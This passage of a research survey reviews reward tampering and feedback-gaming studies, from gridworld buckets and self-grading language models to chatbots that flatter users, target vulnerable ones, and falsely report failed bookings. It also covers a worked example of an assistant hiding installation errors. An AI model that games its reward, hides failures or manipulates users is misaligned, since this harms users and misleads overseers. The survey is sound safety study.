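Byrnes's *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) is about whether training has gone far enough to make an agent follow its reward closely. Byrnes describes an AI that works somewhat like a brain, with two kinds of learning. One updates its beliefs, as when someone learns that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, and the other updates its desires, as when someone tries a new activity and enjoys it. The second kind gradually makes the AI's desires match its reward function, including the parts the designer got wrong.

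If the shaping goes on long enough, the webcam robot will come to like whatever gets the button pressed, which may include threats against the watcher's family. The designer could stop updating its desires while it still likes jokes and tidying, but let it keep learning about the world.

Stopping the updates early helps only if the robot already wants the right things. Byrnes doubts the common hope that the intended goal is simple enough for a robot to learn before the exceptions. He expects an AI to learn "don't get caught being misleading" before "don't be misleading", which is about as simple, because people show their annoyance when they catch a lie. Suppose the webcam robot breaks a vase. If the watcher frowns only when the pieces are in view, the robot may first learn to sweep them out of the camera's sight, and stopping the updates then would preserve the wrong desire.

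Byrnes calls the smaller danger of stopping early path dependence. The robot's final goals depend on what it happened to learn first, as in Brown and Young's mazes, where the order of training changed which object an agent preferred. A robot that understands its own training could also stop it early by avoiding experiences that would change its desires, just as Byrnes has never smoked because he doesn't want to become someone who craves cigarettes. This protects the watcher if the robot already wants the watcher to be well, but a robot that wants to fall over a lot will avoid the lessons that would correct that desire.

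Byrnes considers it a bigger problem that ideas like "human flourishing" are loose bundles of associations, which can conflict in new situations. He asks whether an AI that wants to be helpful should talk an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith. People who face such a question keep consulting their own moral reactions. An AI whose desires have stopped changing would have to apply an old idea to a new case without those reactions to guide it. A commenter objected that Claude already reasons sensibly about fairly unfamiliar cases, using moral intuitions from its training. Byrnes had partly answered this in a footnote, where he says the internet is so full of science fiction and people's opinions of it that most of the strange cases anyone thinks to ask about aren't really new to a language model.

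In these terms, goal misgeneralization can occur when the updates stop too soon, and specification gaming can occur when they continue. A robot can therefore go wrong even if it doesn't pursue its reward, like the agent that ran past the coin. If it does follow its reward closely, it can exploit every flaw in the watcher's judgement.

Byrnes suggests that designers might block some changes of desire and allow others, but he has no plan for choosing which, and calls the situation "pick your poison". He finds too much shaping easier to think about in advance, since a designer can at least look at the reward function and ask what would score highest. Researchers disagree even about how bad the result of too little shaping would be. Some expect human extinction, while others expect a good future that falls well short of what was possible. Byrnes leans towards the catastrophic end, but admits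 that this is more a hunch than an argument.

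## Experiments that let agents alter their own reward signal

Several researchers have given a learning agent both a task and an easy way to change its reward signal, to test what training does when tampering is possible.

The first such experiments were small demonstrations. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a garden where every watered tomato plant has a 3% chance of drying out at each step. The agent's reward is the number of tomatoes that look watered, and if it steps into a bucket, all of them look watered. A hidden measure of success counts the tomatoes that really are watered. Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms on this and other small grids, for a million steps per run. Both learned to collect the visible reward but did badly on hidden measures that differed from it. In 2016, Aslanides had made a similar point using a planning agent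 in a maze where one tile sets all later rewards to the maximum.

In these worlds, tampering earns the most, so an algorithm that ends up in the bucket has correctly maximized its reward. Leike and colleagues ask how the agent could tell the bucket from an ingenious sprinkler. More recent experiments train the same learner with and without the means to tamper, to measure what difference the opportunity makes.

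### Language models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting tested their lemma about tampering, which covers the care robot's photograph, on language models. If honest work earns at most r per step on average, each honest step costs the agent at least

1/(1 − γ) − [r + γ/(1 − γ)] = 1 − r

The discount factor γ cancels out, so manipulation wins even for a myopic agent that cares only about its next reward.

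In the language-model version, each action consists of an answer and a grade between 0 and 1 that the model gives that answer. If the grade is the reward, the model can get the maximum reward by writing a 1 after any answer, even nonsense, while grading honestly earns it less unless the answer is perfect.

Africa and Ting trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether a film review is positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. They used REINFORCE for 500 rounds in each of three conditions, cycling through 100 examples.

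| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | What sets the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | The true score |
| Honest | Yes | The true score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

Grade inflation is the average grade minus the average true score. On summaries, it was about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition and 0.55 in the Honest one. The two conditions use the same prompts and differ only in what sets the reward, so the gap of 0.37 measures the effect of controlling the reward. That control can't explain the other 0.55, because models in the Honest condition gained nothing from a high grade. Africa and Ting call this remainder overconfidence. Harsh scoring may also contribute, since the true score measures overlap with a reference summary and can be low for a good summary in different words.

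Inflation was much smaller on film reviews, at about 0.20 in the Selfgrade condition. Africa and Ting suggest that a guaranteed grade of 1 is more attractive when the model has low confidence in its answer. The limit on grades may be a simpler explanation. No grade can exceed 1, so a model that judges 80% of reviews correctly can inflate its grades by at most 0.2 on average.

Llama's true score on summaries was about 0.05 in the Selfgrade condition, compared with 0.20 in the Control condition. Nothing in the Selfgrade condition rewards a good summary, so the lower score doesn't show that the model gave up one reward for another. Mistral still got 75% of its sums right while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat the task and the tampering as two sources of reward that add up, but Mistral got no reward for correct sums and may just have kept an ability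 it already had. Africa and Ting don't report how many times they repeated each run.

A model can control its reward without explicitly grading itself. *Co-rewarding* (2025) examines methods that train language models on mathematics problems without the correct answers. One method has the model answer each problem several times and rewards the answer that most attempts agree on. Accuracy rose briefly and then fell to near zero, because the model had learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

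### A button that satisfies every need

A fairer test would give the agent a reward for the task as well as one it can tamper with. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, ran such a test with a "homeostatic" reward, which an agent receives for keeping its internal needs satisfied, much as eating relieves hunger. Some researchers have proposed such rewards as a safer target because an agent's need limits how much relief it can get.

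The main task is a maze called DoorKey. The agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps, which earns nearly 1 point if it is quick and nothing if it fails. It also has three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need h starts at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, grows a little at every step, and shrinks when the agent does the thing in question. The reward for satisfaction is the fall in the total drive D:

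D = h₁² + h₂² + h₃²

reward = D(before) − D(after)

To make tampering possible, Metoyer changed an action that normally does nothing so that it resets all three needs to zero. The drive starts at 0.75, so taking this action at the start earns 0.75. Suppose each need then grows by 1/160 per step and nothing else relieves it. After 16 steps, each need is at 0.1 and the drive is at 0.03. The agent has lost 0.03 points, and taking the action again earns them back. However often the agent does this, its total from satisfaction never exceeds 0.75.

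An agent with the button still earns more by solving the maze. In the 200 random layouts Metoyer checked, the best solution was always worth at least 1.46 after discounting, while an agent that fails to solve the maze can get at most 0.75. The best policy is therefore to press the button once or twice and also solve the maze, so an ideal agent would lose nothing by having the button.

The trained agents did do worse because of it. They learned with PPO, a widely used algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy, for two million steps per run. A run counts as solved if the agent succeeds in at least 90% of attempts during the last tenth of training. Metoyer tried DoorKey with and without normalisation, a common step that rescales the learning signal in each batch of experience. In the second maze, KeyCorridor, the agent must find a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball.

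| Maze | Growth of each need per step | Normalisation | Solved without the button | Solved with the button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | On | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | On | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | On | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Within each row, the runs differ only in whether the agent has the button. With normalisation on, 11 of 20 runs solved DoorKey using the task reward alone. Adding the slow-growing needs raised this to 20, and adding the button as well cut it to 1. So the needs helped only when the agent couldn't satisfy them by pressing the button.

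Metoyer calls this wireheading, although the agents' choices stayed close to random and they did not press the button constantly. In DoorKey with slow-growing needs, they pressed it on 6% to 10% of steps late in training, compared with the 14% expected from choosing among the seven actions at random. With fast-growing needs, they pressed it on 19% to 27%. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only about one in six. Nearly all of them had reached the goal by chance early on, but of the 77 runs that reached it and later failed, only seven had first partly learned to reach it. The button therefore mostly kept agents from learning the task, rather than causing them to abandon a skill they already had.

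Metoyer offers an untested explanation. A random agent presses the button about 91 times in a full episode, which probably keeps its needs low and earns it most of the 0.75 points. That leaves little satisfaction to gain by learning, and the frequent small reliefs may drown out the rare reward for reaching the goal. If this is right, a learner that explores differently might cope with the button. We can't tell from this experiment, because nearly all the runs used the same PPO settings apart from normalisation.

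Penalizing button presses worked in DoorKey when the penalty was large enough. With a penalty of 0.01 per press, 3 of 20 runs solved the maze. With 0.1, all 20 did, though they took longer to learn than agents without a button. Metoyer had predicted that 0.1 wouldn't be enough. Nine of the 23 hypotheses recorded in advance turned out wrong. Such a small penalty can work because the key and the door relieve the needs anyway. In a simplified version of the maze with slow-growing needs, the best use of the button adds only about 0.012 points.

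This penalty is automatic, and the agent can't block it. For the care robot, the penalty would have to come from a person who notices the tape on the lens, so the same remedy could give the robot a reason to keep that person out of the house.

Even without the button, some agents found another way to satisfy a need. When the needs in DoorKey grew by 1/30 per step, 18 of 20 agents kept dropping the key and picking it up again. This is specification gaming, since the agents really did pick up the key each time. It was also a poor strategy. Agents that did this when needs grew even faster averaged −0.94 points, because their other two needs stayed almost completely unsatisfied. An analysis of what earns the most reward would have predicted neither this habit nor the failure with the button.

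### A reward that a search had selected

Metoyer had designed this reward by hand, so a better one might withstand the button. Metoyer's companion study, *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), used a computer to search for one. Each candidate reward had four needs: to see a new view, pick something up, drop it, and open or close something. Three numbers described each need: its weight, how much one event relieved it, and how fast it returned.

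Metoyer tried 120 candidates with each of two search methods. One drew them at random, and the other, CMA-ES, shifted each new batch towards candidates that had done well. A candidate's score was the agents' average success rate over all of training, in DoorKey and one other task. Metoyer then retrained agents on the three best candidates from each method and kept one winner per method.

The best reward function found by CMA-ES rewards the first pickup, the first drop and the first opening or closing in each episode. Only new views can earn reward repeatedly. The function also helped in a harder maze that the search had never used. Agents trained with it there averaged 46% success over training, compared with 0.4% for agents given only the task reward.

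Metoyer then trained new agents on this reward in DoorKey, 20 with a free reset button and 20 without. All 20 runs without the button solved the maze, but only 4 of the 20 with it did. Success over training averaged 83% without the button and 14% with it. In a separate set of runs, agents with only the task reward averaged 29%. As before, the agents with the button acted fairly randomly, and late in training they pressed it on only about 8% of steps.

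The maze, the reward and the learner were the same in both conditions, so the button caused the collapse. Searching could still produce a resistant reward, because the button didn't exist during this search and candidates got no credit for withstanding it. Metoyer recommends including foreseeable exploits in future searches but hasn't tried this, and it wouldn't cover exploits that nobody foresees.

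### Refusing to learn from a suspicious reward

To set a penalty, the designer must know which action to penalize. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) instead have the agent screen its own experience. The agent uses its current values to decide whether to learn from a new experience, much as the agent in Everitt and colleagues' work judges the future by its present reward function. The method works with algorithms that store past experiences and keep learning from them.

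1. The agent starts with a set of experiences that contain no tampering. From these it learns a reward model, which predicts the reward for each action in each situation, and a value function.
2. When it has a new experience, it compares the actual reward with the predicted one. If they are close, it stores the experience and carries on learning.
3. If they differ, it makes two copies of its networks. One copy trains with the new experience included, and the other trains for equally long without it. In the grid experiments, this typically took 5,000 updates.
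4. It simulates what each copy would do from the same starting points. Each copy's score is the reward that the agent's present reward model predicts for the simulated steps, plus its present value function's estimate of what would follow.
5. If the copy that learned from the new experience scores at least as well as the other, the agent stores the experience. Otherwise it discards the experience and starts a new episode.

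One of the test grids is a version of Everitt and colleagues' world of rocks and diamonds. A diamond in the goal area earns 1 point per step and a rock loses 1, until the agent reaches a switch that makes each rock earn 10. The agent's reward model predicts −1 for a rock, so the first reward of 10 triggers the check. The copy that learns from it starts to favour rocks. The current reward model still assigns rocks a negative reward, so this copy scores lower and the agent discards the experience.

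Opryshko and colleagues tested the method on four grids and three simulated robot bodies, with ten runs each. In one robot task, an arm is supposed to reach a target that moves between episodes, but it can also earn a single 50-point bonus by staying in a small hidden region for 15 steps. The ordinary learning algorithms exploited the flaws in their rewards. The screened agents did about as well on the intended task as agents trained on the true reward.

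Screening accounts for only part of the method's success. In another test, Opryshko and colleagues froze the reward model after the first stage, when it had learned from untampered experience, and let the agent learn from the model's predictions without any screening. This agent did as well as one trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks.

One of the other two tasks has a shortcut that loses points only when a supervisor is present. The agents with the frozen model did far worse on this task than the screened agents, which is the clearest evidence that screening helps.

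The other is the tomato garden, where the comparison isn't fair because the researchers gave the screened agent a model that tracks the real tomatoes, and it ran its simulations on that model. Without the model, screening doesn't keep the agent away from the bucket. This is a serious gap, because the bucket is the only one of the seven exploits that replaces what the agent sees.

The care robot would have the same problem with its photograph. Once the photograph is up, the robot sees a smile and earns 1 point, as its reward model predicts, so those minutes would never trigger the check. If its simulations also consist only of camera images, covering the lens with the photograph will appear to make the resident happy.

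Opryshko and colleagues prove that if the agent's scores are always within ε of the true value, it will never store an experience that makes the resulting policy worse by more than 2ε. If the scores are accurate to within 5 points, for example, the agent won't store an experience that makes the policy worse by more than 10. But that accuracy depends on the reward model. If the early data in a boat race already reward the agent for collecting boosts, the method won't stop it from collecting boosts instead of finishing the race. The method might even reject a designer's later attempt to fix the reward, since a corrected reward also differs from the prediction.

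The method can work with little early data. In one grid, 300 training steps in a safe version of the world were enough to prevent the exploit in all ten runs, but the method gave no protection without any such steps. For the robot bodies, the data came from random movement, because it rarely triggers the exploits. Training the robots took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as usual. Detection also became less reliable when the researchers showed ten supervisors instead of one, although nothing else about the task changed.

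### Would an agent look for the switch?

None of these agents had to search hard for a way to alter its reward. In Metoyer's mazes, pressing the button is one of only seven actions, and Africa and Ting's models had to write down a grade every time. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) lets a language model overwrite the program that scores its answers, and says that this is a way to study the behaviour, not how companies usually set up coding systems. These experiments show that a way to tamper with the reward can spoil learning, or that learning will exploit it, once the agent has come across it, but they provide much less evidence about whether an agent would go looking for one.

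The robot arm came a little closer to discovering an exploit for itself. Random movements are very unlikely to hold it in the hidden region for 15 steps. But when the target appeared there by chance, the arm earned the bonus by doing its job. The ordinary learner consistently learned the exploit this way, which shows that an agent can find a way to tamper without looking for one.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) put four language models into a text version of the tomato garden without training them on it. The prompt showed the grid and the available actions but didn't explain the goal or the reward. Each model played 100 episodes of 50 steps.

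| Model | Observed reward (maximum about 55) | True performance (maximum about 15) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |

Çağatan and Zhao consider the gaps consistent with exploiting the bucket. Three of the models evidently spent some time in it, but a model that stayed there would have scored much closer to 55. The three models may have wandered in without understanding what the bucket did. In another of the grids, one model walked onto a tile that shut it down because it mistook the tile for something to collect. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models on other tasks from the same collection, the gap between observed and true reward widened. The models settled on whatever first earned reward and didn't discover the safer policy.

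*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports unplanned tampering in a large training project. The developers trained a language model to predict how a computer environment would respond to an agent's actions, and a second model judged how realistic the predictions were. The first model could learn to insert praise for its own work into its predictions, which raised its scores without making the predictions more accurate. The developers added a rule-based check to part of the reward and gave no credit for self-praise where the correct output was fixed.

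This case is better evidence than one in which researchers deliberately provided a button, although the trick was not hard to find. The model only had to add a few words to text that a machine judge was going to read anyway. If a person had been scoring, the same trick would have been an attempt to manipulate them, but none of these experiments include people whom an agent could manipulate, follow or confine.

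## Robots and chatbots trained on people's reactions

*Robot gains Social Intelligence through Multimodal Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qureshi, Nakamura and colleagues, 2017) describes an attempt to teach a robot to greet strangers by trial and error. Researchers from Osaka University placed the robot in a cafeteria, a department's reception and several common rooms, where people provided the reward.

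### A robot that learned to shake hands

The robot was Pepper, a humanoid model with cameras in its head. The researchers hid a touch sensor under a woollen glove on its right hand. Pepper could wait, look towards a person, wave, or hold out its hand. When it held out its hand, it earned 1 point if the sensor registered a touch and lost 0.1 points if not. The other three actions earned nothing. On each of 14 days, Pepper collected experience for about four hours and then stopped while its network trained on the recordings. It took 13,938 actions in total.

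Besides learning when to hold out a hand, the network learned to wait when a person was using a laptop, carrying things or walking away. It chose to wave at someone coming downstairs, although waving earned no reward, because a wave could lead to a handshake later. Three volunteers judged its choices in a separate set of recorded scenes and considered 95.3% of them right.

The people in the cafeteria met a robot that acted mostly at random. To make Pepper try everything, Qureshi and colleagues had it choose all its actions at random at first, and planned to reduce the random share to 10% over 28,000 steps. The experiment ended about halfway through that schedule, when roughly 55% of its actions were still random.

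The penalty determined how pushy the robot became. Suppose a person accepts a handshake with probability p and a refusal loses c points. Leaving later rewards aside, it pays to offer a hand when

p − c(1 − p) > 0, which means p > c/(1 + c)

With a penalty of 0.1, the chance of success has to be above 9% for an attempt to be worthwhile. With a penalty of 1, it has to be above 50%, and with no penalty any chance is enough. Qureshi and colleagues trained five versions with penalties from 0 to 1, and the versions at either extreme behaved as this calculation suggests. The robot with no penalty always tried to shake hands, and it pestered people because it lost no reward for bothering them. The one with a penalty of 1 was reluctant to try. The volunteers' judgements agreed best with the version that had a penalty of 0.1.

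The sensor couldn't distinguish a hand from anything else that touched it. According to *Intrinsically motivated reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction in the real-world* (2018), which describes the same set-up, the robot responds to a touch by grabbing an object, "hopefully the person's hand". A tray pressed against the glove would presumably have earned the point too. Pepper had little chance to exploit this, because none of its four actions could move it across the room to a tray.

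### A robot that learned what made students laugh

The closest real counterpart to Turner's webcam robot is a robot comedian. Weber, Ritschel and colleagues (2018), in *How to shape the humor of a robot*, replaced the watcher and the button with a webcam, a microphone and software that recognised smiles and laughter. Their robot could tell three types of joke, make funny sounds, pull faces, or combine these. After each performance, its reward was

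R = ½ (average smile) + ½ (average laughter)

Both averages are of the software's confidence scores, from 0 to 1, for detecting a smile or a laugh. They cover the time from the punchline to the end of the performance.

Each of 24 students heard two sessions of 25 performances, lasting 10 to 15 minutes. In one session, the robot tried every category once and then usually picked whichever had the best estimated reward. In the other, it chose at random. Half the students heard the learning robot first.

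Over both sessions, learning made no difference to how much the students smiled and laughed. In the first sessions, with 12 students per robot, the learning robot got significantly more smiles and laughter. Students who started with it stayed amused when the random robot took over, and students who started with the random robot never became as amused. Weber and colleagues attribute this to first impressions. Comparing only first sessions avoids this carryover, but they chose that comparison after seeing the data, so the result needs repeating.

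The learning robot also repeated itself. A single category supplied at least seven of the 25 performances 88% of the time with the learning robot, compared with 17% with the random one. Students rated the random robot higher on some questions, and Weber and colleagues suspect that the students enjoyed its variety. The reward measured the response to each joke, so it would register boredom only once students smiled less. Timing also caused errors, because a student who took a while to understand a joke could laugh during the next performance, and the laugh would count towards that one.

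Neither study reports a robot cheating its sensors. The designers had chosen every action in advance, and the worst either robot could do was hold out an unwanted hand or tell a bad joke. These limits probably explain the robots' good behaviour better than the rewards do. If the comedian robot had been able to wake people up, the same reward would have encouraged it to do so, as long as someone laughed.

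Later designs have added more signals. *A MultiModal Social Robot Toward Personalized Emotion Interaction* (2021) plans to reward a Pepper robot based on people's gestures, facial expressions and speech, together with their own ratings of how they feel. The ratings could reveal that a smile was only polite. But the robot might be able to influence the ratings too.

### A hand between the camera and the object

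A simulated robot hand found a way to satisfy people without doing its task. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a method in which a person repeatedly watches two short clips of an agent and picks the one that looks closer to the goal. The system fits a reward function to these choices, and the agent learns to earn that reward. About 900 choices, less than an hour of a person's time, were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

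A robot hand trained on human evaluators' approval was supposed to grasp objects. Instead, it learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it. The evaluators approved because they couldn't judge depth from the picture.

Like the webcam robot's habits, this trick needn't involve an intention to deceive. The hand may have blocked the camera's view by chance in some clips, which people then preferred. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. This worked because someone had noticed the trick and could change what the evaluators saw.

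### What the evaluator sees and what the evaluator believes

*When Your AIs Deceive You* gives a general account of such failures. A person sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and rates the agent on that belief. Let s be everything that happened, G(s) its true worth, and o what the person saw. If B(s′ | o) is the probability the person gives to each possible course of events s′, then what happened will look as if it were worth

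G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) G(s′)

The person overestimates the agent when G_obs is higher than G and underestimates it when G_obs is lower. Training on the person's choices favours the policy with the highest average G_obs, which may not have the highest average G.

This can go wrong in two ways, both defined by comparing one policy with another. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it looks better than the other and makes the person overestimate it more. It shows *overjustification* if it makes the person underestimate it less but is actually worse. The paper's example of overjustification is a doctoral student who meets an adviser for one hour a week. The student could explain the past week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest of the time to plan. Spending the whole hour on past work would give the adviser a more accurate picture but leave no time for planning.

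In a worked example, an assistant installs some drivers, which is worth 1 point, and can then try to install a second program. The person sees only a log. The assistant can try openly, or use a command that keeps any error out of the log. Suppose the second installation succeeds half the time. If the log shows only the drivers, the person thinks the assistant is as likely to have hidden a failure as to have stopped there.

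| What happened | True worth | What the log shows | How it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both installations worked | 11 | Two successes | 11 |
| The second failed openly | −4 | An error | −4 |
| The second failed and the assistant hid it | −5 | Only the drivers | −2 |
| The assistant stopped after the drivers | 1 | Only the drivers | −2 |

The −2 is the average of 1 and −5. Trying openly is worth 3.5 on average and appears to be worth 3.5. Hiding errors is worth only 3, because people dislike hidden failures, but it appears to be worth 4.5. Training therefore favours hiding errors, which is deceptive inflation.

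More suspicion would help in this case, because hiding errors stops looking better once the person is more than 5/6 sure that a short log means a hidden failure. But suspicion can also cause the opposite fault. Suppose the installation works only one time in ten, and the person is 90% sure that a short log means a hidden failure. The best choice is to stop after the drivers, which is worth 1, but the short log makes it look worth −4.4. Trying the installation openly is worth −2.5 and also looks worth −2.5, because the log shows that nothing was hidden. Training therefore favours the open attempt, even though it will probably fail.

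*When Your AIs Deceive You* proves that this pattern holds generally when each state always gives the person the same view. If one policy looks best without being truly best, and a truly best policy doesn't look best, then the first policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both compared with the second. In small tests with a simulated evaluator, the trained agents' choices mostly matched the theory.

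A designer could try to correct for the evaluator's limited view. When the training method was given exactly what the evaluator would believe after seeing each log, it found the best policy in three of four test cases, one of them by luck. Nobody knows a real person's beliefs that precisely, and even complete knowledge may not be enough. In the first case, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was ready to hide an error, so the person's choices can't show which kind of success they prefer.

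"Deceptive" here describes a policy's effect on people's beliefs, not a motive, so the hand in front of the camera counts as deceptive. The mathematics also assumes that what the person sees depends only on the state of the world, and leaves out an AI that tells people how its work went, as chatbots routinely do.

### Chatbots that found the vulnerable users

For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The main chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already undergone safety training. In each round, the chatbot held many conversations, and a training method called KTO then made replies rated thumbs-up more likely and replies rated thumbs-down less likely.

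The conversations covered four situations in which a rating might reward the wrong thing.

| Situation | What won approval | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-like chat wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Support for the wish | To encourage it |
| A user wants to book a trip, but the booking tool fails out of the user's sight | No mention of the error | To claim that the booking had worked, or to cast doubt on the trip |
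| A user wonders whether to try something harmful for the first time | Advice that led the user to try it and enjoy it | To leave out the drawbacks |
| A user asks a political question | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

At first, the chatbot showed almost none of this behaviour outside the third situation. It found replies that got more approval only through random variation in what it wrote, but it learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds.

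At first, every simulated user rewarded bad replies. Williams and colleagues considered this unrealistic for the therapy chats, so they made most users reward sound advice and only a minority reward encouragement of their harmful wishes. The background notes described this minority as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users made up just 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It still did this when the notes didn't say that these users were gullible.

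An example with invented numbers shows why the average rating gives little warning that a chatbot is targeting dependent users. Suppose independent users rate sound advice 0.9 and encouragement 0.1, while dependent users rate sound advice 0.3 and encouragement 0.9. If 2% of users are dependent, the average rating is 0.888 when everyone gets sound advice and 0.116 when everyone gets encouragement. It is 0.9 when independent users get sound advice and dependent users get encouragement. The ratings therefore reward the chatbot for targeting the 2%, but a developer watching the average would see it rise by only 0.012.

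The main weakness of the study is its simulated users, which the researchers designed to reward bad replies. Williams and colleagues concede that their set-up for advice on harmful choices is unrealistic. They argue that the danger remains if even a few real users give such ratings. They also point to another study from the same time, in which feedback from real evaluators led models to mislead those evaluators about whether answers were correct. Paid evaluators should be harder to exploit than users, because a chatbot usually knows nothing about the particular evaluator who will rate it, whereas users reveal a good deal about themselves in conversation.

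### Hearts and early goodbyes

Meta tried a similar method on real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart emoji that people can attach to replies from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about 0.1% of replies get one. The researchers trained a model on a million examples to predict which replies would get a heart, and used its predictions as a reward alongside two others, for helpfulness and safety. They then randomly assigned users to one of three chatbots, each of which answered about a million prompts.

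| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users give the hearts, while the helpfulness score comes from a model trained on expert judgements. Most of the extra hearts seem to have come from a warmer, more excited tone. The largest increases were in role-play, relationship support and casual company. The 28% increase is small in absolute terms, at 128 hearts per 100,000 replies instead of 100.

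The farewells arose because people often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, which makes replies containing "bye" twice as likely as the average reply to get one. Chatbots rewarded for hearts learned to end conversations and asked about half as many follow-up questions. At the highest reward weight, in one conversation the chatbot repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish.

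Rewarding a chatbot for the number of messages could have encouraged the opposite fault. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examines chatbots that respond to a user's goodbye with guilt or other pressure to stay, in lines such as "I exist solely for you". The study does not train a chatbot on such lines, but it considers why they might keep people talking. A user might enjoy the exchange, feel guilty, or get angry and write more messages to complain. The reward would count all of these the same, so it could favour a chatbot that annoys people just as they are trying to leave.

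### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to please or agree with users at the expense of accuracy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

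The update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment and did not measure how much each change contributed. The Meta experiment is better evidence of what a reward based on reactions does, because its three chatbots differed only in the weight given to that reward.

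The more serious failure was in the checks before release. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the standard tests looked good, though none of them measured sycophancy, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. OpenAI gave the test and trial results more weight than the testers' doubts and released the update. Part of the training reward and part of the testing before release therefore relied on users' reactions, so a model that had learned to please users would do well on both.

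OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the Sunday night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday. It also promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to block a release over poor behaviour even when users' ratings look good.

### Approval now and regret later

Users give ratings during or just after a conversation, before they know how the advice will turn out. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated system to check 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for any that might lead people to believe false things, hand over their moral judgements, or act against their own values. The most common severe problem, a serious risk of distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In some conversations, the assistant confirmed elaborate stories of persecution, and in others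 it wrote romantic messages that users apparently sent word for word.

In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk were more likely than average to get a thumbs-up. Some users who had sent messages written by the AI later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings may partly reflect a real wish to defer to someone else, and they don't show that training on ratings caused these conversations. But training a model on those ratings alone would reward it for producing more of them.

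Such conversations appeared to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know whether this was because of changes in the models, in the kinds of people who left ratings, or in how much users trusted AI.

### What reduces the problem

The simplest remedy is to give people's reactions less weight. When Han and colleagues cut the weight on hearts from 0.3 to 0.1, the repeated goodbyes disappeared, although single goodbyes remained more common than before. They suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply also scores well for helpfulness, which might allow a goodbye at the end of a conversation but not in the middle.

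Ordinary safety training helped much less. Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into every round, in some runs as up to 75% of the data, but this did not greatly reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy chats. It did improve the chatbot's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxic language, making the chatbot look safer than it was. Those tests were already poor at finding the problem, since the trained chatbot scored about the same as the original when only 2% of users were vulnerable.

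The researchers also had another language model remove harmful replies from the training data. This often helped, but no version worked best in every setting. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter caught most of the harmful replies, but the chatbot still learned bad behaviour from borderline cases that got through. In the booking conversations, the chatbot stopped lying about successful bookings and instead learned to talk people out of their trips, which was harder for the filter to detect. For example, it would mention the weather in New York.

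Another approach limits agreement directly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces how people's choices can bias the reward and lead the model to agree with users more than it did before training. It proposes changing the training to prevent this increase. Among the policies that don't increase agreement, the method selects the one whose replies are closest to those ordinary training would have produced. A limit on agreement wouldn't stop a premature goodbye or a false claim about a booking, since neither depends on sharing the user's opinion.

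Part of the disagreement over whether training causes sycophancy may come from how researchers measure it. They often count how many answers a model changes after a user objects. If an objection lowers a model's confidence by ten percentage points, a model that was 90% sure keeps its answer, while one that was 55% sure may switch, even though the objection affected both equally. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that training after the initial learning from text mostly changes how firmly a model holds its answers, and has much less effect on how much a user's claim sways it. The paper also cites research in which turning a user's statement into a question reduced sycophancy more than explicit instructions did.

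### Intrusive goals or habits

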